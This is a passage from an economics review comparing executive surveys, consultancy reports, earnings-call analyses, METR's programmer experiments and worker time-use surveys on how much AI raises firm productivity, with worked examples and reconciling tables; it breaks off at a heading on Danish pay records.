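Optimism could produce the same numbers. A finance chief has exact revenue figures but usually no record of output per worker, so enthusiasm for AI can influence the answer about output more. Executives whose firms have spent money on AI also have a reason to believe it works. Among firms that invested, those that spent more in 2025 did not have significantly larger implied gains that year, but those that spent more over the two years did expect larger gains in 2026. A delay between spending and results would explain this, but so would executives expecting more from AI because they had spent more on it.

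The researchers have evidence that the panel's forecasts are good in general. They compared expected and actual growth in revenue, prices, unit costs and wages for 14 sectors over four years, and the averages matched closely. This suggests that the executives know their businesses, but it is little evidence that they can predict how much revenue growth AI will cause. The researchers also list optimism among the limits of their data.

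Executives may also have taken "output per worker" to mean how fast people finish tasks. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that firms seem to think of productivity as better workflows and task efficiency, with revenue assumed to follow. But saved time will not raise revenue later unless the firm uses it to sell more.

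The best evidence for this reading comes from regressions that appeared in the March version but not in the May one. Firms that invested in AI mainly to make production more efficient perceived gains 1.1 points larger in 2025 than other firms that invested in AI, and so did firms that wanted better decisions and management. Neither group had larger implied gains. Firms that used AI to reach or serve customers had implied gains 0.8 points larger, but did not perceive larger gains in output per worker. Finance chiefs seem to have been thinking of internal processes when they answered the productivity question, and of customers when they answered the revenue question.

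Two details count against this explanation. Before the productivity question, the questionnaire asked investing firms about "improving labor productivity" as a motive and defined the phrase as more revenue or output per worker. Firms that sought production efficiency also expect implied gains 1 point larger in 2026, which is consistent with the delay account, but this second result disappears when the researchers weight firms to match the economy.

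Repeating the questions at the end of 2026 would help to separate the three explanations, because each leads to different answers.

| If the gap is due to | Perceived gain reported for 2026 | Implied gain reported for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed revenue | near the forecast of 3.0% | near the forecast of 1.8%, and largest at firms that perceived gains in 2025 |
| Optimism | probably below the forecast | below the forecast |
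| Task speed | near the forecast | still low, even at firms that have used AI for years |

Optimism about the past could also keep the perceived gain high, and the table cannot fully separate that optimism from task speed. To separate them, the researchers could ask half the panel about output per worker and the other half about revenue per worker. If the gap nearly vanished in the group asked about revenue, most of it would come from how executives understand "output". The researchers could also ask what employees did with the time they saved. In May, Graham said that the team would next ask how companies classify their AI spending, to prepare for more precise questions later.

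### Equipment, efficiency and prices

To see where the implied gains come from, Baslandze and colleagues applied the growth-accounting identity to the executives' answers. They set capital's share of income at 0.4 in manufacturing and construction, 0.2 in low-skill services and 0.3 elsewhere. Capital here means the book value of property, equipment and intangible assets such as software.

Suppose the insurance broker's finance chief says that AI has not changed the value of its equipment and software. Capital per employee still rises 3 percent, because the broker has fewer employees. With a capital share of 0.3, capital deepening accounts for 0.9 points of the implied 6 percent gain, and TFP accounts for the remaining 5.1.

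Across the surveyed firms, capital deepening accounts for about 15 percent of the implied gain, whereas in the 1990s it contributed about as much to productivity growth as higher TFP did. The difference makes sense because most firms rent AI instead of buying it. Small firms planned to put 65 percent of their 2026 AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, and large firms 54 percent. Accountants treat subscriptions as running costs, and the capital belongs to the technology companies that own the data centers. Planned AI spending for 2026 was also modest, with a median of $12,500 among small firms and $300,000 among large ones.

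The researchers checked capital deepening's 15 percent share of the implied gain by estimating AI capital from spending instead of from executives' answers about book value. They counted hardware and systems developed in-house as capital and left out subscriptions. This put the share at 16 percent for 2025 and 24 percent for 2026. They had detailed budgets for only 183 firms and assumed that the others divided their spending similarly. Still, by either method, most of the implied gain does not come from capital deepening.

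The researchers call the rest revenue-based TFP because they calculate it from revenue rather than from value added adjusted for prices, so it can rise without any gain in efficiency. If the broker uses AI to personalise its offers and can then charge 2 percent more for the same policies with the same staff, revenue per employee rises by 2 percent. All of that counts as revenue-based TFP, although the broker has arranged no more insurance than before. Statisticians would ideally count part of the increase as output if customers pay more because the service is better, but it is only a higher margin if they pay more because the broker has learned how much each customer will pay.

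Higher prices account for most of the revenue growth that finance chiefs expect, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of AI. In the second quarter of 2026, respondents to the CFO Survey expected revenue to grow by 6.5 percent that year and their own prices by 4.7 percent, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026).

Falling prices can also hide real gains. If every broker in a city uses AI to arrange policies with less work, and competition forces them all to lower their commissions, output per worker rises but revenue per worker may not. The perceived gain would then permanently exceed the implied gain, even without any delay, optimism or misunderstanding. The executives would be right about output, and customers would receive the benefit through lower commissions.

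### New products and customers, or lower costs

Executives whose firms had invested in AI also rated the importance of their reasons for doing so. Production efficiency had the highest average, 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, while reducing labor costs scored 2.0 and reducing other costs 1.8. The researchers then compared the implied gains of firms whose executives rated a reason very or extremely important with those of other firms, controlling for sector and the other reasons.

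| Important reason for investing | Difference in implied gain, 2025 | Difference in implied gain, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| New or better products | +0.8 points | +1.2 points |
| Reaching or serving customers | +0.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Production efficiency | −0.2 (not significant) | +1.0 points |
| Reducing labor costs | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Reducing other costs | −0.2 (not significant) | −0.2 (not significant) |

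The firms that gain most in revenue per employee are therefore not the ones that set out to cut costs. This would help explain why executives report so little effect on jobs, because a firm that sells more with AI still needs its staff. Firms that invested in AI to reduce labor costs do expect it to lower their employment in 2026, by about 1 percentage point more than other firms that invested in AI expect.

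The regressions favor this result because implied gains are calculated from revenue and staff numbers. Using AI to sell more raises the implied gain immediately, but using it to waste less material does not, even though value added rises. When the researchers gave more weight to larger employers, the link with customers disappeared, and firms that wanted to reduce labor costs expected implied gains 2.2 points larger in 2026. Reasons and sector together account for only 6 percent of the variation in implied gains for 2025 and 13 percent for 2026.

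The regressions also don't show that AI caused the gains. A company with a promising new product may invest in AI to develop it, and its finance chief may then credit AI with sales that the product would have brought in anyway. Some of the gains from reaching customers may also be business taken from competitors, which adds nothing to national output.

### Reconciling the two surveys

An implied gain of 0.6 percent in one year seems to contradict Yotzov and colleagues, who found a gain of 0.29 percent over three years. Their figure for US executives, who are the right comparison, was 0.24 percent.

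| | CFO Survey | Four-country survey, US panel |
|---|---|---|
| Looking back | 12 months | three years |
| Productivity question | "output per worker"; revenue and employment separately | "the volume of sales per employee" |
| Price changes | included in revenue | excluded by the word "volume" |
| Smallest increase offered | 1 to 5%, counted as 3% | less than 5%, counted as 2.5% |
| Largest increase offered | more than 10%, counted as 15% | more than 5%, counted as 7.5% |
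| Weighting of main results | every firm equal | more weight to larger employers |
| Average so far | perceived 1.8%, implied 0.6% | 0.24% |
| Average expected | perceived 3.0%, implied 1.8%, in one year | 2.25% in three years |

The difference in period makes the contradiction worse, because the three years include 2025 and should show at least as large a gain unless AI had reduced productivity earlier. But the CFO Survey's question is ambiguous. An executive asked how AI affected revenue "over the last 12 months" may report how much the effect grew during the year, or how much higher revenue was than it would have been without AI. The second answer includes gains from earlier years. The March version explains one result in these terms, as output compared with what it otherwise would have been. If most executives answered this way, 0.6 percent is the total effect so far and can be compared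 directly with 0.24 percent.

The values assigned to the answers explain part of the remaining difference. Suppose that 88 percent of firms in the CFO Survey had an implied gain of zero, 10 percent had a gain of 3 percent, and 2 percent had a gain of 15 percent. This invented distribution has an average of 0.6 percent and fits the standard deviation and percentiles in the researchers' appendix. Under the four-country survey's values, the gains of 3 and 15 percent would count as 2.5 and 7.5 percent, and the average would fall to 0.4 percent. Other distributions would also fit, but in any of them a few firms in the top category strongly affect the average. In the invented distribution, 12 percent of firms have a gain, which is close to the 9 percent of US executives who reported any effect on productivity in the four-country survey.

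That leaves a difference of less than 0.2 points. Price increases that executives credit to AI could explain some of it, since only the four-country survey excludes them. The samples also differ, as the CFO Survey includes Duke alumni and many financial firms, but weighting does not lower its average. The employment forecasts are similar: US executives in the four-country survey expect AI to reduce employment by 1.19 percent over three years, or 0.4 percent a year, and the CFO Survey's weighted average for 2026 is a reduction of just under 0.4 percent.

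The perceived gain is much harder to reconcile with the four-country figure. It is the closer counterpart because executives stated the effect on productivity directly in both surveys, yet it averages 1.8 percent, compared with 0.24 percent in the four-country survey. Changing the values in the same way would at most halve the larger figure. The clearest remaining difference is that Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee, while the CFO Survey let executives interpret "output" themselves. US executives report gains well under 1 percent when the question or the calculation refers to sales. This pattern would appear if executives took "output" to mean task speed, but also if revenue were delayed. However, a three-year period gives delayed sales more time to appear, and the gain over three years is still small.

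## Consultancy surveys, earnings calls and why the headline shares differ

Consultancy surveys show gains from AI at a far larger share of companies than central bank surveys do. In the four-country survey, about 11 percent of firms reported any effect on sales per employee. In the 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 37 percent of respondents said that AI had added to their organisation's profit, and 80 percent of those who use AI at work said it had made them more productive.

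The surveys reached different people, but results can also vary widely among the same respondents depending on the question. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, published a survey in January 2025 that asked CEOs how much generative AI had increased or decreased several things at their companies over the past 12 months. More efficient use of employees' time was reported by 56 percent, higher profitability by 34 percent and higher revenue by 32 percent. At least 22 percent of these CEOs therefore reported time savings without higher profitability. All three shares were lower than the shares of CEOs who had expected these gains a year earlier (64, 46 and 41 percent).

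### McKinsey: personal productivity and company profit

For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June. Thirty-six percent of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, while a typical firm in the Bank of England's panel has about 100 employees. The researchers weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, but do not mention weighting them by industry or company size.

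The 80 percent figure comes from a checklist. Respondents who use AI in their own jobs were shown a list of good and bad effects and asked "which of the following describe your experience?" One item was that AI improves their productivity, which someone who saves ten minutes a week can tick as truthfully as someone who saves a day.

News coverage has treated this as the view of ordinary staff. Loran (2026), in *80% of employees feel more productive from AI*, contrasts it with the 37 percent of organisations that see an effect on profit. But 1,078 of the 1,490 people who answered the checklist were executives or senior managers. The share who say AI helps them is similar at every level, so the mislabelling hardly affects the number. However, it wrongly suggests that enthusiastic employees disagree with disappointed bosses, when mostly the same senior people say that AI helps them and that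 it has not raised their company's profit.

The 37 percent is the share of McKinsey's respondents who say AI has made any positive contribution to EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes), though McKinsey does not print the question. The figure has not changed since 2025, although the share of organisations expanding AI across the business rose from 38 to 44 percent. Only 6 percent of respondents attribute at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and also call its impact significant.

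More respondents report gains within single departments. Of the organisations that use AI in supply chain management, 41 percent report that it lowered costs there, and 37 percent of those that use it in marketing and sales report that it raised revenue. Most of these changes fall in the survey's smallest category, which is up to 10 percent for costs and up to 5 percent for revenue. A 5 percent saving in a department that accounts for a tenth of a company's costs lowers total costs by half a percent, which a manager elsewhere in the company may not notice.

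### PwC: revenue and costs

PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories between 30 September and 10 November 2025 for its *29th Global CEO Survey*. Thirty percent said AI had increased their revenue over the past 12 months, and 26 percent said it had lowered their costs. Since 12 percent reported both, 44 percent reported at least one benefit and 56 percent reported neither. Twenty-two percent said AI had raised their costs, a result that received less attention.

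PwC counted only changes of 2 percent or more, according to Search Engine Journal's *56% Of CEOs Report No Revenue Gains From AI*, so a company whose revenue rose 1 percent because of AI is among the 56 percent. This threshold makes the contrast with the four-country survey more striking, since executives there could report a gain of any size over three years and few did.

Several differences explain part of the gap. In PwC UK's *29th CEO Survey*, 21 percent of British CEOs say AI has increased revenue, which is below the global average, and 74 percent see little or no change. PwC's respondents also run larger companies, 28 percent of which have revenue of at least $1 billion. Revenue can rise without any change in sales per employee if the company hires at the same pace, and in the January 2025 survey more CEOs said generative AI had increased their headcount (17 percent) than said it had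 reduced it (13 percent). Lower costs may not affect sales per employee. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. CEOs who are pleased with their AI projects may be more willing to answer a consultancy's questionnaire, and nobody checked their answers against accounts.

A follow-up survey casts some doubt on how well CEOs can judge the effect. Between 15 May and 22 June 2026, PwC (2026) put five questions to 351 of the same CEOs. About half of them (51 percent) had switched between reporting a positive impact, no change and a negative impact in roughly eight months. Some of these switches may reflect real gains or losses from AI, but a CEO who is unsure whether AI changed revenue by 1 or 3 percent could also give different answers in November and June even if nothing had happened in between.

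The totals in PwC's follow-up do not agree. The headline is that 39 percent of CEOs maintained or improved a positive impact, but in the breakdown 18 percent of companies had only lower costs, 4 percent had only higher revenue and 9 percent had both, which adds up to 31 percent. By that breakdown, only 13 percent had higher revenue because of AI, compared with 30 percent in the full survey. The follow-up had 351 respondents, who may not resemble the full sample, so the drop is not good evidence of a decline.

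### What the consultancies sell

McKinsey and PwC both earn money by advising companies on AI. Two of the McKinsey authors lead QuantumBlack, its AI business, and PwC advertises its AI services on the same web page as its survey. This interest could push the numbers up or down, because a consultancy benefits if clients believe that AI pays, but also if they believe that it pays only for companies that adopt it properly.

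McKinsey and PwC both find that the companies gaining most from AI have done more to reorganize or prepare for it. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers, the 6 percent of respondents with a large effect on EBIT, say they have fundamentally redesigned their workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. PwC finds that the 12 percent with both higher revenue and lower costs have gone furthest in building what it calls AI foundations, such as a clear plan and suitable technology.

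These comparisons are weak evidence that redesign or planning produces the profit. The same person judged both the company's methods and its results, and an enthusiast will probably rate both highly. McKinsey had only 92 high performers. PwC adjusted for industry, company size and other characteristics, but acknowledges that its estimates are causal only if it has accounted for everything that affects both the methods and the results.

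### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5 percent of companies' AI pilot programs achieve rapid revenue growth, while most of the rest have little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. Its source was *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report written with Project NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) initiative that develops infrastructure for AI agents. According to Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who examined the report in detail, the claim became known as an MIT finding and contributed to a fall in technology shares.

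The 95 percent comes from the second row of these results.

| Share of all organisations | Investigated | Piloted | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Custom or task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

As Wiblin points out, 80 percent of the organisations never piloted a custom tool, so they could not have had a failed pilot. Of the 20 percent that did pilot one, a quarter succeeded, which makes the failure rate 75 percent. Four in five organisations that piloted a general-purpose chatbot went on to deploy it.

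Challapally and colleagues also define success in two incompatible ways. Alongside the results, they call a custom tool successful if users or executives remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool that broke even would fail this test, as would one that began to earn a return in its second year. In the appendix, they define success as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, and say they measured returns six months after the pilot. A tool could meet that definition without earning anything. Neither definition supports their summary's claim that 95 percent of organisations are getting "zero return".

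The evidence consists of interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, questionnaires from 153 leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. Fortune gave larger numbers, 150 interviews and 350 employees. If the 5 percent refers to the 52 organisations, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three of them. Three successes out of 52 give a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 16 percent, assuming a random sample. These organisations had agreed to discuss their AI projects, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have skewed the sample towards either bold or cautious adopters. They call the figures "directionally accurate".

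The researchers also had a commercial interest. According to Wiblin, all four were developing or selling AI agent systems, and the report recommends such systems as the way to fix failing projects and names NANDA as one of them.

Ten weeks after the Fortune article, the Wharton School reported that 75 percent of enterprises already had a positive return on generative AI. Romero (2025) uses this contrast in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* to explain why he distrusts such numbers. A return is positive as soon as benefits exceed costs, which is a much lower bar than a marked and sustained effect. Other publications also drew on the NANDA report. An advance copy of PwC's 2026 CEO survey links to it alongside a passage on "mounting evidence" that isolated AI projects often deliver no measurable value, so the message PwC and NANDA share should not count as two independent findings.

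The interviews are more useful for showing where companies found savings. The companies mostly kept their own staff, but some ended contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing, which saved $2 million to $10 million a year, and some cut spending on creative agencies by 30 percent.

### How one company can give all the answers

The table below orders the surveys by what respondents had to judge.

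| What respondents judged | Survey | Who answered | Share reporting a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own productivity | Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | people who use AI at work, mostly senior | 80% |
| Efficient use of employees' time | PwC, January 2025 | chief executives | 56% |
| Revenue or costs, changes of 2% or more | PwC, January 2026 | chief executives | 44% |
| Any contribution to EBIT | Tinkoff and colleagues, 2026 | all levels, mostly senior | 37% |
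| Profitability | PwC, January 2025 | chief executives | 34% |
| Sales per employee, past three years | Yotzov and colleagues, 2026 | senior executives | at most 11% |
| Marked and sustained effect of a custom tool | Challapally and colleagues, 2025 | people at 52 organisations | 5% |

A hypothetical wholesaler has 200 employees, revenue of $50 million and costs of $47 million, so its EBIT is $3 million. Its staff use AI to write emails and product descriptions faster. The company also stops paying a translation agency $150,000 a year and spends $50,000 on AI subscriptions instead. It sells the same goods to the same customers with the same 200 people.

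The wholesaler's chief executive can truthfully say that AI has improved her own productivity and that employees use their time more efficiently. The net saving of $100,000 lowers costs by only 0.2 percent, so in PwC's 2026 survey she would report little or no change in costs. It adds 3.3 percent to EBIT, because profit is much smaller than costs, so she can tell McKinsey that AI has contributed to EBIT, although not by enough to make the wholesaler a high performer. Sales per employee are still $250,000, so she would tell a central bank that AI has had no impact on productivity.

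All of these answers are accurate, but the last one does not reflect the saving, which raises value added but not sales. If the wholesaler pays $12 million in wages, its value added (wages plus profit) is roughly $15 million, and the saving raises it by 0.7 percent with no extra hours. If the company had instead saved on its own staff, with 196 employees and the same revenue, sales per employee would have risen 2 percent, to about $255,100.

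The agency has lost $150,000 in sales, so the saving made at its expense is not all a gain for the economy. National productivity rises only if the translators find other work or the agency pays for fewer hours.

### What companies tell investors

Executives also discuss AI on the quarterly conference calls that listed companies hold with investors and analysts, where managers choose what to present. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses the sentences about productivity in transcripts of these calls. Companies increasingly mention AI when they talk about improving productivity, but about 95 percent of the sentences that link the two are about future gains. That fits the executive surveys, where expected effects are several times larger than reported ones. It also means that economists can learn little about present productivity by counting mentions of AI.

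The investment bank Goldman Sachs analyzed earnings calls about the fourth quarter of 2025 and found that 10 percent of S&P 500 companies had measured AI's effect on a specific use, and 1 percent its effect on earnings, according to AllMind's *Goldman finds no relationship between AI and productivity*. Among companies that gave figures, the median gain was about 30 percent, with gains concentrated in customer support and software development. Yet Goldman's economist Ronnie Walker found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the economy, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (2026).

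Both results can be true because few people do the work in question. Suppose 5 percent of a company's staff work in customer support and AI makes them 30 percent more productive. They can handle the same number of requests in 23 percent less time, which saves about 1.2 percent of the company's total hours. Only about 50 companies gave figures, and managers seldom volunteer the results of a failed project, so 30 percent is probably well above the average gain even for these tasks.

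Two quarters later, little had changed. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?*, a report on Goldman's August 2026 analysis, states that 11 percent of S&P 500 companies gave a figure for AI's effect in a specific use and 2 percent gave one for its effect on earnings. Companies that cited productivity gains did not report significantly stronger results, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings*. Earnings per share across the index had grown by 31 percent in a year, but roughly half of that growth came from suppliers of AI infrastructure, whose profits reflect what other companies spend on AI rather than what those companies gain from it.

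Companies may be unable to report a separate number for AI's effect. Goldman's strategists, quoted by Sherwood News, say many companies group AI with broader automation and productivity programs, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, writes in Fortune that he and his colleagues compared opinions about AI with the financial results of US public companies over five years. They combined millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor with thousands of financial performance reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. Managers' optimism about AI had no measurable link to productivity, but employees' opinion of AI was strongly linked to it.

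If managers' optimism does not predict their companies' productivity, surveys that depend on executives' impressions deserve some suspicion. But company accounts vary so much from year to year that a gain of 1 percent could easily go undetected, so the lack of a correlation does not show that the optimists were wrong. Ma concludes from the result for employees that hostility to AI lowers productivity. Low productivity could also cause the hostility, because people at a struggling company have more reason to fear losing their jobs to AI.

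### Reasons to overstate and to understate

According to Ma, managers who have invested heavily in AI come under pressure to show a return, and cutting jobs is a quick way to produce one. Attributing the cuts to AI also looks better to investors than attributing them to weak sales. Announcements of job cuts attributed to AI became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did. Some companies cut jobs to free money for AI before they had spent much on it, so those layoffs cannot have resulted from productivity gains already made with the new systems.

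If managers hope to lift the share price this way, they seldom succeed. The average market reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half of the reactions were negative or near zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. Investors seem to discount such claims. That weakens the incentive to make them, but managers may still do so because they don't know this or want to satisfy their own board.

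Executives also overestimate AI's effects when they are not addressing investors. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent said it had. McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys, so a change of respondents does not explain it. Still, 39 percent now expect a reduction in the coming year. Respondents had little to gain from misleading McKinsey, so they were probably optimistic rather than dishonest.

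Some executives have the opposite motive. Challapally and colleagues write that the executives they interviewed hesitated to reveal how many people they had laid off because of AI. The cuts amounted to 5 to 20 percent of customer support and administrative processing work at those companies. An executive who fears staff unrest, or who wants to hide a cost advantage from competitors, has good reason to say little in public. Executives have less reason to withhold this information from a central bank that publishes only averages. No study has measured how much they hold back.

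Employees may conceal how much AI helps them. Loran argues that when companies justify job cuts with AI, an employee who shows how much time it saves may feel that she is making the case for her own dismissal. She describes an executive assistant who used AI more than her boss knew and worried about being replaced. This is one anecdote, but Challapally and colleagues also found that unofficial use was common. Employees at more than 90 percent of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40 percent of companies had bought a subscription. Executives who do not know about this use cannot credit AI with its results.

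## Checking self-reports against experiments, worker surveys and company records

All of these surveys ask people to compare what happened with what would have happened without AI, which neither executives nor employees can observe. In an experiment, researchers can estimate AI's effect by randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI and comparing the average time the two groups of tasks take. They can then ask the participants what they believe the effect was.

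### METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did both in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and ran the trial between February and June 2025. The 16 programmers who took part had contributed for an average of five years to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

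Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the programmer could use AI for that task. The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 of them with AI allowed, and were paid $150 an hour. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They reported their own working time, including any changes a reviewer asked for, and recorded their screens so the researchers could check.

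| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, while the programmers believed it had taken 80. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few participants, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 2 percent to a 39 percent slowdown. Even a 2 percent slowdown contradicts the programmers' belief that AI had made them faster.

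Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), whether or not they could use AI, but they misjudged the difference AI made. Executives in the central-bank panels know their sales and staff numbers well, but they may misjudge AI's effect too.

The recordings show that with AI, programmers spent a smaller part of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, where they needed less help. Becker and colleagues warn that AI may well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

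### Later results with newer tools

METR's earlier estimate of a 19 percent slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks with the latest tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18 percent for the returning programmers and 4 percent for the new ones. The confidence intervals for the change in task time both include zero, at −38 to +9 percent for the returning programmers and −15 to +9 percent for the new ones.

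METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Some worked on something else while running several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

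*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that AI saved 6 percent of the time overall and 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. Programmers may therefore have some idea of where AI helps, even if they exaggerate how much.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile become much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

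Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten, but she would not have built it without AI, and it adds little to her project. If finance chiefs count such tasks when they judge output per worker, they will report a gain that does not show up in sales.

METR also has reasons to doubt the answers about value. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold change on two or more value questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

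Records of finished code also suggest that programmers at AI companies now produce far more than the first trial implies. Epoch AI, a research group, asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to OpenAI's Codex software. On a small but growing share of the days when someone contributed, the estimated work exceeded 24 hours. These estimates overstate the time saved if engineers would never have made some of the changes by hand.

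At Anthropic, contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic accomplishes. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old.

As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that compared perceived and measured gains among the same people was its own 2025 trial. The 39-point error in that trial comes from 16 specialists using tools that are now well behind the best. It shows that experienced people can badly misjudge AI's effect on their own work, but the figure can't be used to correct every survey.

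### Larger gains in other experiments

Experiments before METR's had found that AI made programmers faster. Becker and colleagues cite time savings of 56 percent in a 2023 experiment by Peng and colleagues and 21 percent in a 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues inside a company. Weber and colleagues found that programmers with AI met 65 percent more of a task's requirements in the same time.

All three used artificial tasks. Peng and colleagues, for example, asked participants to write a very basic web server, a common exercise that probably appeared many times in the AI's training data. Studies of real work found increases of 14 to 51 percent in the number of lines of code, saved changes or submissions. But AI can raise all of these without making anyone more productive, because it may write longer code for the same function, and programmers may split their work into smaller pieces.

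Outside programming, experiments have found that AI helps inexperienced people most. But a worker who finishes one step sooner may still have to wait for a colleague to do the next. When researchers offered Microsoft's Copilot assistant to randomly chosen office workers, the workers mostly used it for tasks they could do without coordinating with others.

Such bottlenecks appear in the software company Faros AI's data on 22,000 programmers in 4,000 teams, which *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews. By May 2026, individuals were still completing more work with AI, but review time, bugs per programmer and failures per submission had all grown several times faster than their output. A team that writes 20 percent more code delivers no more software to its customers if its reviewers cannot keep up.

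Experimenters also create better conditions for using AI than most employers do. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants are told to use AI and often trained in it, whereas only 36 percent of workers in a survey by the consultancy BCG felt properly trained. Staff who choose their own tools may pick a weak model or use a good one on the wrong tasks.

### From task to firm

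Three quantities connect time saved on a task with a firm's productivity:

**gain in output per hour ≈ share of hours affected × time saved on those hours × share of saved time turned into output**

A hypothetical software company has 100 employees, 30 of whom are programmers who spend half their time writing code, so AI affects 15 percent of the company's hours. If AI cuts coding time by 20 percent, the company saves 3 percent of its hours. Reviewers spend one extra hour for every three the programmers save, which reduces the saving to 2 percent. If half of that time goes into features that customers pay for, and the rest into internal tools and meetings, output per hour rises by about 1 percent. The company's finance chief could reasonably tick "no impact" if sales vary by several percent a year, even though the programmers can truthfully say that they code much faster.

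A quarterly survey of US workers aged 18 to 64 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming can provide the first two quantities for the whole economy. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the results for the second quarter of 2026. In the week before the survey, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work. AI assisted with 6.3 percent of all work hours, and workers estimated that it had saved them 2.2 percent of all work hours.

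For every 100 hours worked, 6.3 involved AI, and the same work would have taken 2.2 hours longer without it. Without AI, the tasks it now assists with would have taken 8.5 of 102.2 hours, or 8.3 percent. AI cut the time for those tasks by 2.2 of 8.5 hours, or 26 percent. Multiplying 8.3 percent by 26 percent again gives a saving of about 2.2 percent of hours.

The overall saving rose from 1.6 percent in the third quarter of 2024, almost entirely because more people used AI. Dividing the hours saved by the share of workers who use AI gives a saving of about 5.6 percent of working time per user in both periods, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. Surprisingly, this did not grow as the tools improved, though light use by newcomers could be lowering the average despite larger gains among experienced users. Savings also vary widely among users. ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute,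 reports that about a fifth of users saved four hours a week or more in November 2024.

No one has measured the third quantity, the share of saved time that workers turn into output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated that the time savings of late 2024 implied a 1.1 percent rise in productivity across the workforce, but any such estimate depends on that share. The table below shows how the 2026 figures change with the share, and how they change if workers saved only half the time they reported.

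| Share of saved time turned into output | Productivity gain if workers are right (2.2% of hours saved) | Gain if they saved half as much (1.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Half | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| A quarter | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A tenth | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In November 2025, US executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.24 percent over three years. That figure is compatible with workers judging their time savings correctly but turning only a tenth of that time into output, or with workers overestimating their savings twofold and using a quarter of the time they actually save to produce more. Comparing the executive and worker surveys cannot distinguish overestimated savings from real savings that do not raise sales.

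In the CFO Survey, by contrast, finance chiefs perceived a gain of 1.8 percent, which is close to the share of hours that workers say they save. The two figures would be close if the finance chiefs had reported time savings instead of sales.

### Danish pay records

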